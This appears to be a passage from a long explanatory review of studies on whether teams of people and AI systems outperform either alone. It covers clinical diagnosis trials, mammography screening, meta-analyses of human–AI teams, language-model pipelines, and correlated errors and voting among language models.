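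In the ulcerative colitis study, much of the improvement can't have come from following the AI advice. Physicians gave 70 more correct final answers than correct first answers. Of these, 33 came from cases in which the physician and the AI system had disagreed, because switching to the AI answer was right more often than wrong. The other 37 came from cases in which they had agreed. Physicians abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right one 15 times. If the question had only two possible answers, as Campagner and colleagues' framework assumes, the AI system had given the same wrong answers that the physicians then corrected.

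A second look at the case may explain this. The doctors in Cabitza and colleagues' study also improved slightly without an AI diagnosis, from 78.8% to 80.9%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A control group that reconsidered its answers without help would show how much of the gain comes from the AI system. This matters a lot for ulcerative colitis, because without those 37 answers the team's lead over the physicians alone falls below one percentage point.

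The colorectal result is more reliable because it comes from 504 video clips and a working AI tool. Of the 359 additional correct answers, 287 came from disagreements. In five of the other six datasets, the researchers simulated the AI system. Complementarity depends on which cases the AI gets wrong, and a simulated system may get different cases wrong than a real one would.

### Physicians with language models

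A language model can take in the patient's history as well as the test results, so the physician may have less private information to add. Two randomised trials compared physicians using GPT-4, a 2023 model, with physicians using only conventional resources such as medical reference sites. Both also tested GPT-4 alone, so either trial could have shown complementarity.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians could have scored much higher by copying its answers.

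Goh and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), where 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but physicians using it did about as well as GPT-4 alone, with a difference of 0.9 points (95% interval from 9 points worse to 7 points better). The trial therefore shows augmentation, since physicians did better with GPT-4 than without it, but it doesn't settle whether there was complementarity, which would require them to do better than GPT-4 alone as well.

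The difference between diagnosis and management could matter because a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong, may not reconsider it. Since a management plan has many parts, the physician can add a forgotten test or precaution that the model suggests and keep the rest of the plan.

Charles Friedman stated the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics in 2009 as the claim that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 commentary in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, argues that results in which AI alone beats physicians with AI contradict this theorem. They don't, because the theorem doesn't compare the assisted person with the resource alone. The first trial by Goh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theorem,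 because physicians in that trial hardly improved when they used AI.

The commentary also points out that written cases do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which physicians normally do themselves. A written case therefore gives the model most of what the physician knows about the patient. This raises the information overlap and leaves less room for complementarity than a real consultation would.

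Physicians have begun to discuss what happens if the gap persists. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay arguing that autonomous AI will quite possibly provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in some parts of medicine. One reason, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), is that clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model. The knee MRI counts are an example.

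### Diagnoses pooled by a computer

If physicians struggle to combine their own judgment with an AI's, a computer can do it for them. Zöller and colleagues (2025) had five language models diagnose 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online, then used a computer to merge the ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups made up of only one or the other.

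This comparison included AI alone, both as single models and as groups, so it does show complementarity. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a news report on the research, attributes the gain to AI systems making different mistakes from people. Steyvers and colleagues found the same with noisy photographs. Pooling is especially effective for open-ended diagnoses because there are many possible wrong answers. Two independent parties who are both wrong will usually name different diseases, so if they name the same one, they are probably right.

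No physician in the study saw a model's answer, so the result concerns the information in the two sets of diagnoses. A clinic would get the gain only if it used the computer's combined list unchanged, or if its physicians rarely overrode the list wrongly. It would also have to collect each physician's diagnosis before showing any AI output. Otherwise the physicians would start to repeat the models' mistakes, and the combined list would lose the differences between diagnoses that make it accurate.

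### AI-supported mammography screening

Most of these studies used past or written cases. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested AI in actual breast cancer screening, with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read each of those with the highest scores, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the AI system's scores and, for the riskier mammograms, its marks on suspicious areas.

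Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and required 44% fewer readings. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate is not always better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings that the earlier screening may have missed.

*The Lancet* published the results on that outcome in early 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with about the same rate of false alarms.

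The trial shows that radiologists with AI can match or exceed two radiologists without it while doing much less work. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial had no AI-alone arm and cannot show whether radiologists with AI did better than the AI system would have done alone.

The trial's AI scores cannot fully settle this afterwards because of the selective labels problem. Women whom the radiologists did not recall had no biopsy, so a slow-growing cancer that the AI system had flagged might go undetected for years. To find out, researchers would need to do further tests on at least a random sample of the women whom only the AI system would recall.

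## Meta-analyses of human and AI teams

Physicians and AI systems together outperformed either alone on some tasks but not on others, so one experiment can't show what usually happens. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for features associated with larger or smaller effects. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments that yielded 370 comparisons.

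These experiments predate current models. Few of them used generative AI, and in 65 of the comparisons the researchers only simulated an AI system.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues measured each difference by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of the standard deviation of participants' scores:

g = J · (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

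| Team compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two members | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity. The complementarity estimate is fairly robust, since it stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single paper is left out. The augmentation estimate may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

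Converting g into percentage points is hard because g depends partly on how many cases each participant judged. Participants typically judged about 30. If each had a 75% chance of being right on every case, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about eight points, and a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of about two points. With 500 cases per person, luck would produce a standard deviation of only two points, and the same two-point loss would give a g of about −0.9.

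On average, the teams in the table did better than people and probably no worse than AI, but worse than the better of the two. All three results can hold because the better member changes from one experiment to another. Suppose a person scores 60 and an AI system 80 on one task, and their team scores 76. On a second task, the person scores 80, the AI system 60 and the team 82. The team averages 79, which is above each member's average of 70 but below 80, the average of the better score on each task.

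The true effects also vary widely. Their estimated standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the team beat its better member in 44% of the 315 comparisons of decision accuracy.

### Which teams gained and which lost

Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong to illustrate how much the task can matter. The interface, participant pool and accuracy of the AI system were the same for each task.

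| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The team of people and AI was less accurate than the AI system alone on hotel reviews, and more accurate than either the people or the AI system alone on birds. Yet the AI system raised people's accuracy more on the reviews, by 14 percentage points, than on the birds, by nine.

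The full set of experiments shows the same pattern.

| | Comparisons | Team against the better member | Team against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. The bird result fits this. People would have stayed at 81% if they had kept their own answer in every disagreement, so they must have recognised many of the images on which they should switch to the AI system's answer.

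But the overall pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at using advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI output. As in the clinical datasets, if the person performs better alone than the AI system, any improvement on the person's own performance is enough for complementarity, but if the AI system performs better, the improvement must exceed the gap between them. People working with a stronger AI system appear to have closed somewhat more than half of that gap, but this estimate is rough because the two averages may be based on different standard deviations.

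The table's second contrast is between decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, and creation tasks, which call for an open response such as text or an image. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance (interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines an idea, which people may supply, with routine elaboration, which AI can do well.

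Another possible reason is that AI was weaker than people on most creation tasks at the time. The teams outperformed AI alone by 1.07 on these tasks, and people alone by 0.52. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature in a separate regression, so they can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the type of task and how much from people having been better at it.

Explanations made almost no difference. The average was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without them. Displaying the AI system's confidence also had no significant effect.

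Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, an AI system learned to classify images and to pass on those it predicted a person would classify better. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for AI alone. In another, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI system, which then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the system alone. In the third, people edited AI summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. Three experiments are too few to establish that dividing the work helps, but in the first two, nobody had to decide when to overrule the AI system.

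The team's average result against its better member rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may reflect progress in how researchers design these studies. However, the team's gain over people alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while its result against AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The later studies may therefore have used AI systems that were weaker relative to their participants, which makes complementarity easier to achieve.

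### Experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. A paper still had to measure people alone and people with AI, but it no longer had to measure AI alone. They found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61).

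Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured AI alone. In these, the teams did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The interval overlaps the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that teams have become worse, but the upward trend of 2020 to 2023 did not continue. The experiments that measured AI alone may differ from the other 88%, for example if researchers tend to include the comparison when they expect AI to do well.

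Division of labour was associated with better team results relative to people alone (p = 0.005) and to the better team member alone (p = 0.031). Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002), unlike in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for new experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap across studies.

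AI agents carried out most of the review. OpenAI's models screened the papers and extracted the figures, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. The pipeline can add new studies as they appear, but it accepts only peer-reviewed ones, so its evidence will tend to lag behind the newest models.

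### Chances to learn

People need to know how each of two sources relates to the truth to make the best use of both, but few of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants a way to find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the same 74 papers for how much opportunity participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

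Berger and colleagues argue that the discouraging average is partly due to these designs. The table gives their estimates of team performance relative to the better member, with 95% intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all studies, the estimated advantage of feedback is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The evidence for a difference is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4, which means the data are 2.4 times more probable if feedback makes a difference than if it doesn't. For studies with explanations, the estimated advantage is 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and the Bayes factor is 21. For studies without explanations, the Bayes factor is 0.59, which slightly favours no difference.

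In their interpretation, an explanation helps once people can check whether the AI system was right. If the system's explanation for several images is the bird's beak, and a person then learns that it was wrong on most of them, they have a reason to distrust that explanation next time. When people don't learn the correct answers, a plausible explanation may only make them more willing to agree with the system.

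However, none of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback. The estimates come from comparing sets of studies that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so they can show that complementarity was more common where people received feedback, but not that feedback caused it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* has a large influence on the comparison because it supplies 36 of the 98 comparisons with feedback, by Berger and colleagues' count. In that study, people and the AI were so evenly matched that a small improvement was enough for complementarity, whether or not anyone learned. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the other study features added in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but a combination of features could still explain them.

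In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explanations didn't increase the team's gain even though people received feedback. This is evidence against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations work, though other kinds of explanation might do better.

The counts need checking. Berger and colleagues list figures for the ten feedback studies that add up to 68 comparisons instead of 98. They also count 172 comparisons with explanations, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues list 142.

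Most studies report only average performance over a whole session, which combines early cases with later ones, when people may have learned something. In three datasets that recorded each case separately, Berger and colleagues found that people came to follow a better AI system more closely, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

Thirty cases are also very few for learning whether a person or an AI system is more accurate. Suppose the AI system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 11 of 30 cases. Even with feedback after each case, there is an 18% chance that the person will have been right in most of the disagreements and will conclude that the AI system is less accurate. Learning which kinds of cases each handles better would take many more cases.

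An experiment could settle the causal question by giving two randomly assigned groups the same cases and advice, but telling only one group the correct answers. To test whether people learn, it should run for several sessions and compare the groups' performance on later cases. A positive result would apply most directly to work where people soon find out the correct answer, unlike cancer screening.

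### Differences between people

An average also hides differences between people, and someone who is good at a task may not be equally good at using AI for it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate the two abilities with item response theory, a method that is common in educational testing. It estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version,

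log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate each person's ability to work alone and, separately, their ability to work with AI. The difference is the person's gain from AI, adjusted for question difficulty. Without the adjustment, someone who got easier questions in the AI condition would seem to benefit more than they did.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions. They report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23, a modest difference for two such different models. They call these gains "synergy", but the comparison is with people working alone, so the gains are augmentation. In Kong and colleagues' analysis of the same two models, workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone.

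The most able people still performed best with AI, but less able people gained the most. Part of that pattern could come from measuring gains in percentage points. If AI adds 1.5 to everyone's log-odds of a right answer, a 50% chance rises to 82%, while an 88% chance rises only to 97%.

People who were better at inferring what others know and think, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people have a better sense of what the AI system knows and adapt their messages to it. If people can learn this skill, training could improve a team without any change to the model, but the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that training would work.

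### Beating the better member

The comparison with the better member is demanding partly because researchers identify that member from the results, whereas a hospital has to choose before it has them. If the hospital knew only that AI was better in about two-thirds of past comparisons, it might choose AI every time. The team's average against that policy is 0.30, compared with −0.23 against the better member.

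Choosing the better member after seeing the results also introduces a small bias. Suppose a person, an AI system and their team are all equally good, and an experiment estimates the unaided human score from 50 people. The team will be compared with those people's score when they happen to do better than expected, and with the AI score when they do worse. The average g would be about −0.06 even though the team is no worse than either member. This bias disappears when one member is clearly better, so it can explain only a small part of the −0.23.

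A more basic limitation is that none of these averages measures complementary information. They are calculated from how well each party did, not from R(Z and S), the best that anyone could have done with both judgments. In the hotel review study, people were barely better than chance, so their answers may have had almost nothing to add to the AI system's. The best attainable accuracy may then have been close to 73%, and the four-point loss would come entirely from people overruling the system when it was right. Another team could lose the same four points when the best attainable accuracy was 90%. The two losses would look similar in the meta-analysis, but only the second team would have much to gain from better training or a better display.

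Berger and colleagues call for more studies to publish their data case by case, so that others can examine how people learn. Analysts could use the same data to tell such teams apart.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. In *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 meta-analysis, one referee objects that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI system makes 50 errors, two of which cost 100 points each and the rest one point each. With a person checking, there are 60 errors, but only one is serious. The team is less accurate than the AI alone, but the total loss falls from 248 points to 159.

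The team in this example passes the strict test once the payoff accounts for serious errors, so the example doesn't count against the test itself. But such errors are hard to observe. If one case in 1,000 leads to a serious error, a set of 30 test cases has only a 3% chance of containing one, however many people judge the same set. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that reflect how serious different errors are. They also replied that the weaker comparison, with the person alone, is appropriate where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

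Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a record of complementarity as evidence that a decision process is reliable, a role they call "evidential rather than constitutive". They start from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor with AI support needs to know whether that process is reliable. Proper validation, trained users and continued monitoring also count as evidence that it is.

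They give the example of an AI system that never makes a mistake. No team can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, but a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable. They also describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining them brings a slight gain in accuracy, but each extra check takes up the examiner's time and delays court cases. Ferrario and colleagues therefore count complementarity as efficient only if

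(better member's error − team's error) / cost of working together

exceeds a minimum that the institution sets in advance. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, since organisations might then pursue small gains over the better member and neglect the reliability of the whole process.

This argument is convincing for the patient, and it could go further. A patient who knows the team's error rate learns little more from hearing that each member alone would have done worse.

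If a hospital may use the AI system alone, a gain over the unaided doctor isn't enough to justify keeping the doctor on the task, because the system might do better without her. In the example of the perfect AI system, the strict test correctly shows that the doctor's involvement doesn't improve the diagnoses. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital should instead compare the doctor's performance with and without AI. If either may work alone, the team has to beat the better of the two by enough to justify the cost of the second member, and the hospital should also test dividing the cases between them.

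## Pipelines built from language models

A language model can act as a second source, or it can read one. In February 2026, Guo and colleagues released CompLLLM, a method for training a language model to search a text for information missing from an existing recommendation. In their cardiac dysfunction example, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the vision model's recommendation Z and the radiologist's report T, then produces the second source S, a list of the findings in the report that would improve on Z.

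### How the training works

To build a list of possible findings, the researchers prompt Qwen3-8B seven times per report to name the report's findings, pool the answers and drop findings too rare to estimate reliably (the cutoff is at most 96 reports). The model then checks every report for each remaining finding, again seven times, and the researchers use the majority answer.

Next, they fit a regression that predicts the patient's state from the recommendation and the findings. They start with the recommendation alone and repeatedly add the finding, or pair of findings, that most improves the prediction, stopping when the improvement becomes too small. As in the analyses of recorded decisions, they use the fitted model to estimate the attainable payoff.

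The researchers also use the regression to create training examples. For each report, they select the findings that are present and raise the payoff of the best action for that patient. Qwen3-8B learns to reproduce these lists, along with a written explanation of what each finding adds.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes 12 candidate lists for each report, and each list earns

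(payoff with Z and the list − payoff with Z alone) / (the same gain for the training example's list).

A list scores zero if it names a finding the report doesn't contain, and an empty list scores one if the training example is also empty. Training then raises the probability of the lists that score above the average of the 12.

Suppose a correct diagnosis earns one point and the vision model gives a 40% chance of disease, so the best diagnosis is "healthy". The report mentions an enlarged heart, which raises the estimate to 60%. Naming this finding earns a reward if the patient is sick and a penalty if not. A finding that raises the estimate only to 45% earns nothing, even if it would interest a cardiologist, because the diagnosis stays the same.

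### What the extracted findings add

To check the method, Guo and colleagues built a synthetic task where they knew which two findings the recommendation lacked. CompLLLM recovered both, along with others. It scored 0.67 on a measure that penalises missed and spurious findings, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative.

They then tried three real tasks. For each method, the table shows the accuracy of a regression that combines the recommendation with that method's findings. In the second task, the recommendation is one person's judgment of whether a conversation is toxic, and the state is the majority view of many people. In the third, the recommendation is a language model's verdict on a scientific paper, and the state is whether a conference accepted it.

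| | Cardiac dysfunction | Toxic conversations | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.627 |
| With findings from untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.627 |
| With findings chosen only to predict the state | 0.831 | 0.854 | 0.649 |
| With findings from CompLLLM | 0.839 | 0.878 | 0.692 |

For cardiac dysfunction, CompLLLM's 12 significant findings raised accuracy by two percentage points. A method that ignores the recommendation provides more than half of that gain. The smallest contribution from any one finding was 0.0002, which corresponds to about one patient in a test set of roughly 4,000.

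The finding that added the most information was "negative pneumothorax", meaning no collapsed lung. This is odd because the two physicians who reviewed some of the output said that a collapsed lung has little to do with cardiac dysfunction. Radiologists may mention its absence mainly in otherwise normal reports. The training could also explain the result, because the reward depends on the patient's true state. The model therefore learns to list findings that point towards the state it predicts, and its choice of findings can convey more than the findings themselves. The physicians considered most of the other findings relevant, but one noticed that CompLLLM had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

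Guo and colleagues also tested whether the extracted findings helped another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, predict which papers the conference would accept. It was right 62.7% of the time with the paper alone, 76.8% with the paper and the human reviews, and 79.7% with the paper, the reviews and the findings.

The correct answer in this test is the decision of an area chair, the conference's equivalent of an editor, who had access to the reviews. If a reviewer wrongly calls a paper unoriginal and the area chair rejects it for that reason, a model that repeats the criticism is scored as correct. The increase to 76.8% therefore shows that reviews help predict the decision, but not that they help identify good papers.

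The further gain of 2.9 points is also less certain than the published intervals imply. They extend less than one point either side of each figure, which would take about 10,000 independent judgments. The dataset has 4,991 papers, and the researchers set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. With that many, each figure is uncertain by two to three points, although comparing results on the same papers would make the difference between them more precise.

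### Why a second reading can help

If that gain is real, it needs explaining, because Gemini already had the full reviews and the findings came from those same reviews. Since S is calculated from Z and T,

R(Z and T and S) = R(Z and T).

By the data processing inequality in information theory, no calculation on a text can add information about the state. But R describes an ideal reasoner, which Gemini is not.

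Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reasoner with a limited one. They start from a set V of prediction rules that the reasoner is able to use. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average logarithmic loss of the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(y | x).

The usable information in X is the reduction in that uncertainty,

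I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals R(X) − R(no signal) for a logarithmic payoff. If V is smaller, calculation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

The exclusive-or problem is a simpler case. Suppose the task is to predict whether two coin flips differ, and a text reports both flips. A reader who can only add up a weight for each flip can do no better than forecast 50%, so the text has no usable information for that reader. Adding a note on whether the flips differ provides one bit, which is all there is to know about the outcome. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from the note because it can already work out the answer from the flips.

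*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to information beyond a baseline. The extended measure is how much the best performance improves when a new input is added to the baseline. This is the limited reasoner's version of complementary information value, and it can be positive even when the new input only summarizes the baseline.

Usable information is never negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require that the reasoner can always ignore the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative on a single case. A particular model with a particular prompt may not use the best rule in V, so a longer prompt could make its decisions worse even on average.

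CompLLLM learned from about 3,000 past decisions which comments tend to accompany acceptance, while Gemini received no such examples. The findings may therefore have given Gemini information about how area chairs decide, as well as making the reviews easier to use. Giving Gemini a sample of past decisions along with the reviews would help separate the two effects. A stronger model might gain less from either, since an ideal reasoner who knew how area chairs decide would gain nothing.

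### A formula, a language model and a person

CompLLLM adds a step that reads, whereas in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* each step can change the decision. The task in that paper is to choose how many units of a product to order in each period before knowing the demand. Orders may arrive late or never. The score is the profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

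The formula, a standard method from operations research, estimates demand from past sales and orders enough to reach a target level of stock. The researchers first combined it with Gemini 3 Flash, without any people, in 1,320 test cases.

| Arrangement | All cases | Cases with unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts demand, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
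| Formula recommends, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.385 |

Letting the model forecast demand and the formula set the order worked best when deliveries were reliable. When orders could disappear, the formula kept counting lost orders as on their way and ordered too little, so letting the model decide last worked better.

The model on its own barely responded to the payoffs. When a missed sale cost 19 times as much as storing a leftover unit, rather than the same amount, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the formula but only from 74% to 76% under the model.

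The researchers then ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each person played up to three versions of the game, with a different arrangement in each.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then a person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula, then the model decides | 0.482 |
| The same, with a person giving the model guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula, then the model, then a person decides | 0.534 |

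On average, the full sequence also beat the best alternative for each version of the game (0.484). People helped when they made the final decision, but not when they only gave occasional guidance. In one version, the model sometimes failed to detect that orders had disappeared, and people corrected for this by ordering more. They also adjusted for seasons and sudden changes in demand. The model can do all of these things, so people helped because they made different mistakes, not because they had a different kind of skill.

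An average gain could arise even if no individual did better than both the person and the model working alone, because weak players could copy the model while strong ones ignored it. So the researchers derived a minimum for the share of people who did better than both. They take the better of the person's score and the model's as the score without collaboration. If 60% of these scores fall below some level, but only 20% of the scores with collaboration do, at least 40% of people must have gained. They estimate minimums of 60%, 30% and 36% for the three versions. But each group had only about 20 people, and two samples of that size from the same distribution would typically show a gap of about 17 percentage points by chance. Only the 60% figure is clearly above that, and it comes from the only version in which the average individual gain was also significant.

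### Order and grouping

With three or more agents, a designer must also decide which predictions to combine with which. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* represents a workflow as a tree in which two predictions merge at each branching point. For example, an expert, an assistant and an AI system might each estimate a quantity, with every merger taking a simple average.

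| Grouping | Expert's weight | Assistant's weight | AI system's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and assistant merge first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Assistant and AI system merge first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Whoever joins last gets half the weight, regardless of accuracy. With four agents in a fixed order, there are five possible groupings.

The grouping does not matter if the designer can adjust the weights. If the assistant and the AI system merge first, the designer can still get the first row's result by giving the AI system two-thirds of the weight in that merger and the expert one quarter in the next. The paper proves that suitable weights always exist for weighted averages. Grouping therefore matters most when people follow a fixed habit, such as giving both sides equal weight.

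The paper also proves that a workflow that only selects among its members' answers can never achieve complementarity. This result depends on an unusually strict benchmark, the best member's answer on each case, which would be the unreachable 95% in the knee MRI data. A team that always knew whom to follow would only match this benchmark, but it would easily beat the best single member, which is the usual test.

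Averaging probabilities also fails the strict test, because the average always lies between the two forecasts, and the correct combined probability is sometimes higher or lower than both. For example, if half of all patients are sick and two independent sources each give a patient an 80% chance of disease, the correct combined probability is 94%.

The tree model assumes that all agents make their predictions before any merger. In many real pipelines, each agent sees what the previous one produced, and information can be lost between steps. If a model reads three reviews and passes on only "reject", no later step can recover the reasons without access to the reviews. The inventory players avoided some of this loss because they saw the formula's recommendation, the model's recommendation and the model's reasons.

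### How often models make the same mistakes

A person added to a formula and a language model is a different kind of agent from both. Many pipelines instead add another language model, which may have learned from mostly the same data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

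Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. A tempting wrong option would also attract many models, as it does many people.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it approves wrong answers that it would also have given. A firm that uses a second AI system to review the first may therefore miss the mistakes that both systems make.

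For numerical estimates, a simple formula in *The Universe of Universes* (2026) shows how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. If N equally accurate models have errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, three models are worth 1.18 independent ones, a fourth raises the figure to 1.21, and no number of models can raise it above 1.30.

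The paper compares this correlation with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one noisy forecaster. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because forecasters with different evidence can still make correlated errors. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors whatever evidence they have, since their errors depend only on the outcome. A high correlation means that averaging the forecasts will gain little, but a better rule for combining them might still gain something.

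### Voting and debate

A cheaper way to get more answers is to ask the same model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging 30 answers from one small model typically reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, compared with the 57% to 85% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased. The answers varied independently, but around a wrong value, and averaging can't correct that.

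Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested voting by asking one model for five answers to each question and taking the most common one. It compared this with debate, in which five copies of the model are given each other's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two small models from 2024.

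| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone beat debate, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, voting scored 99% on arithmetic and two rounds of debate scored 76%, but the two were about equal on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

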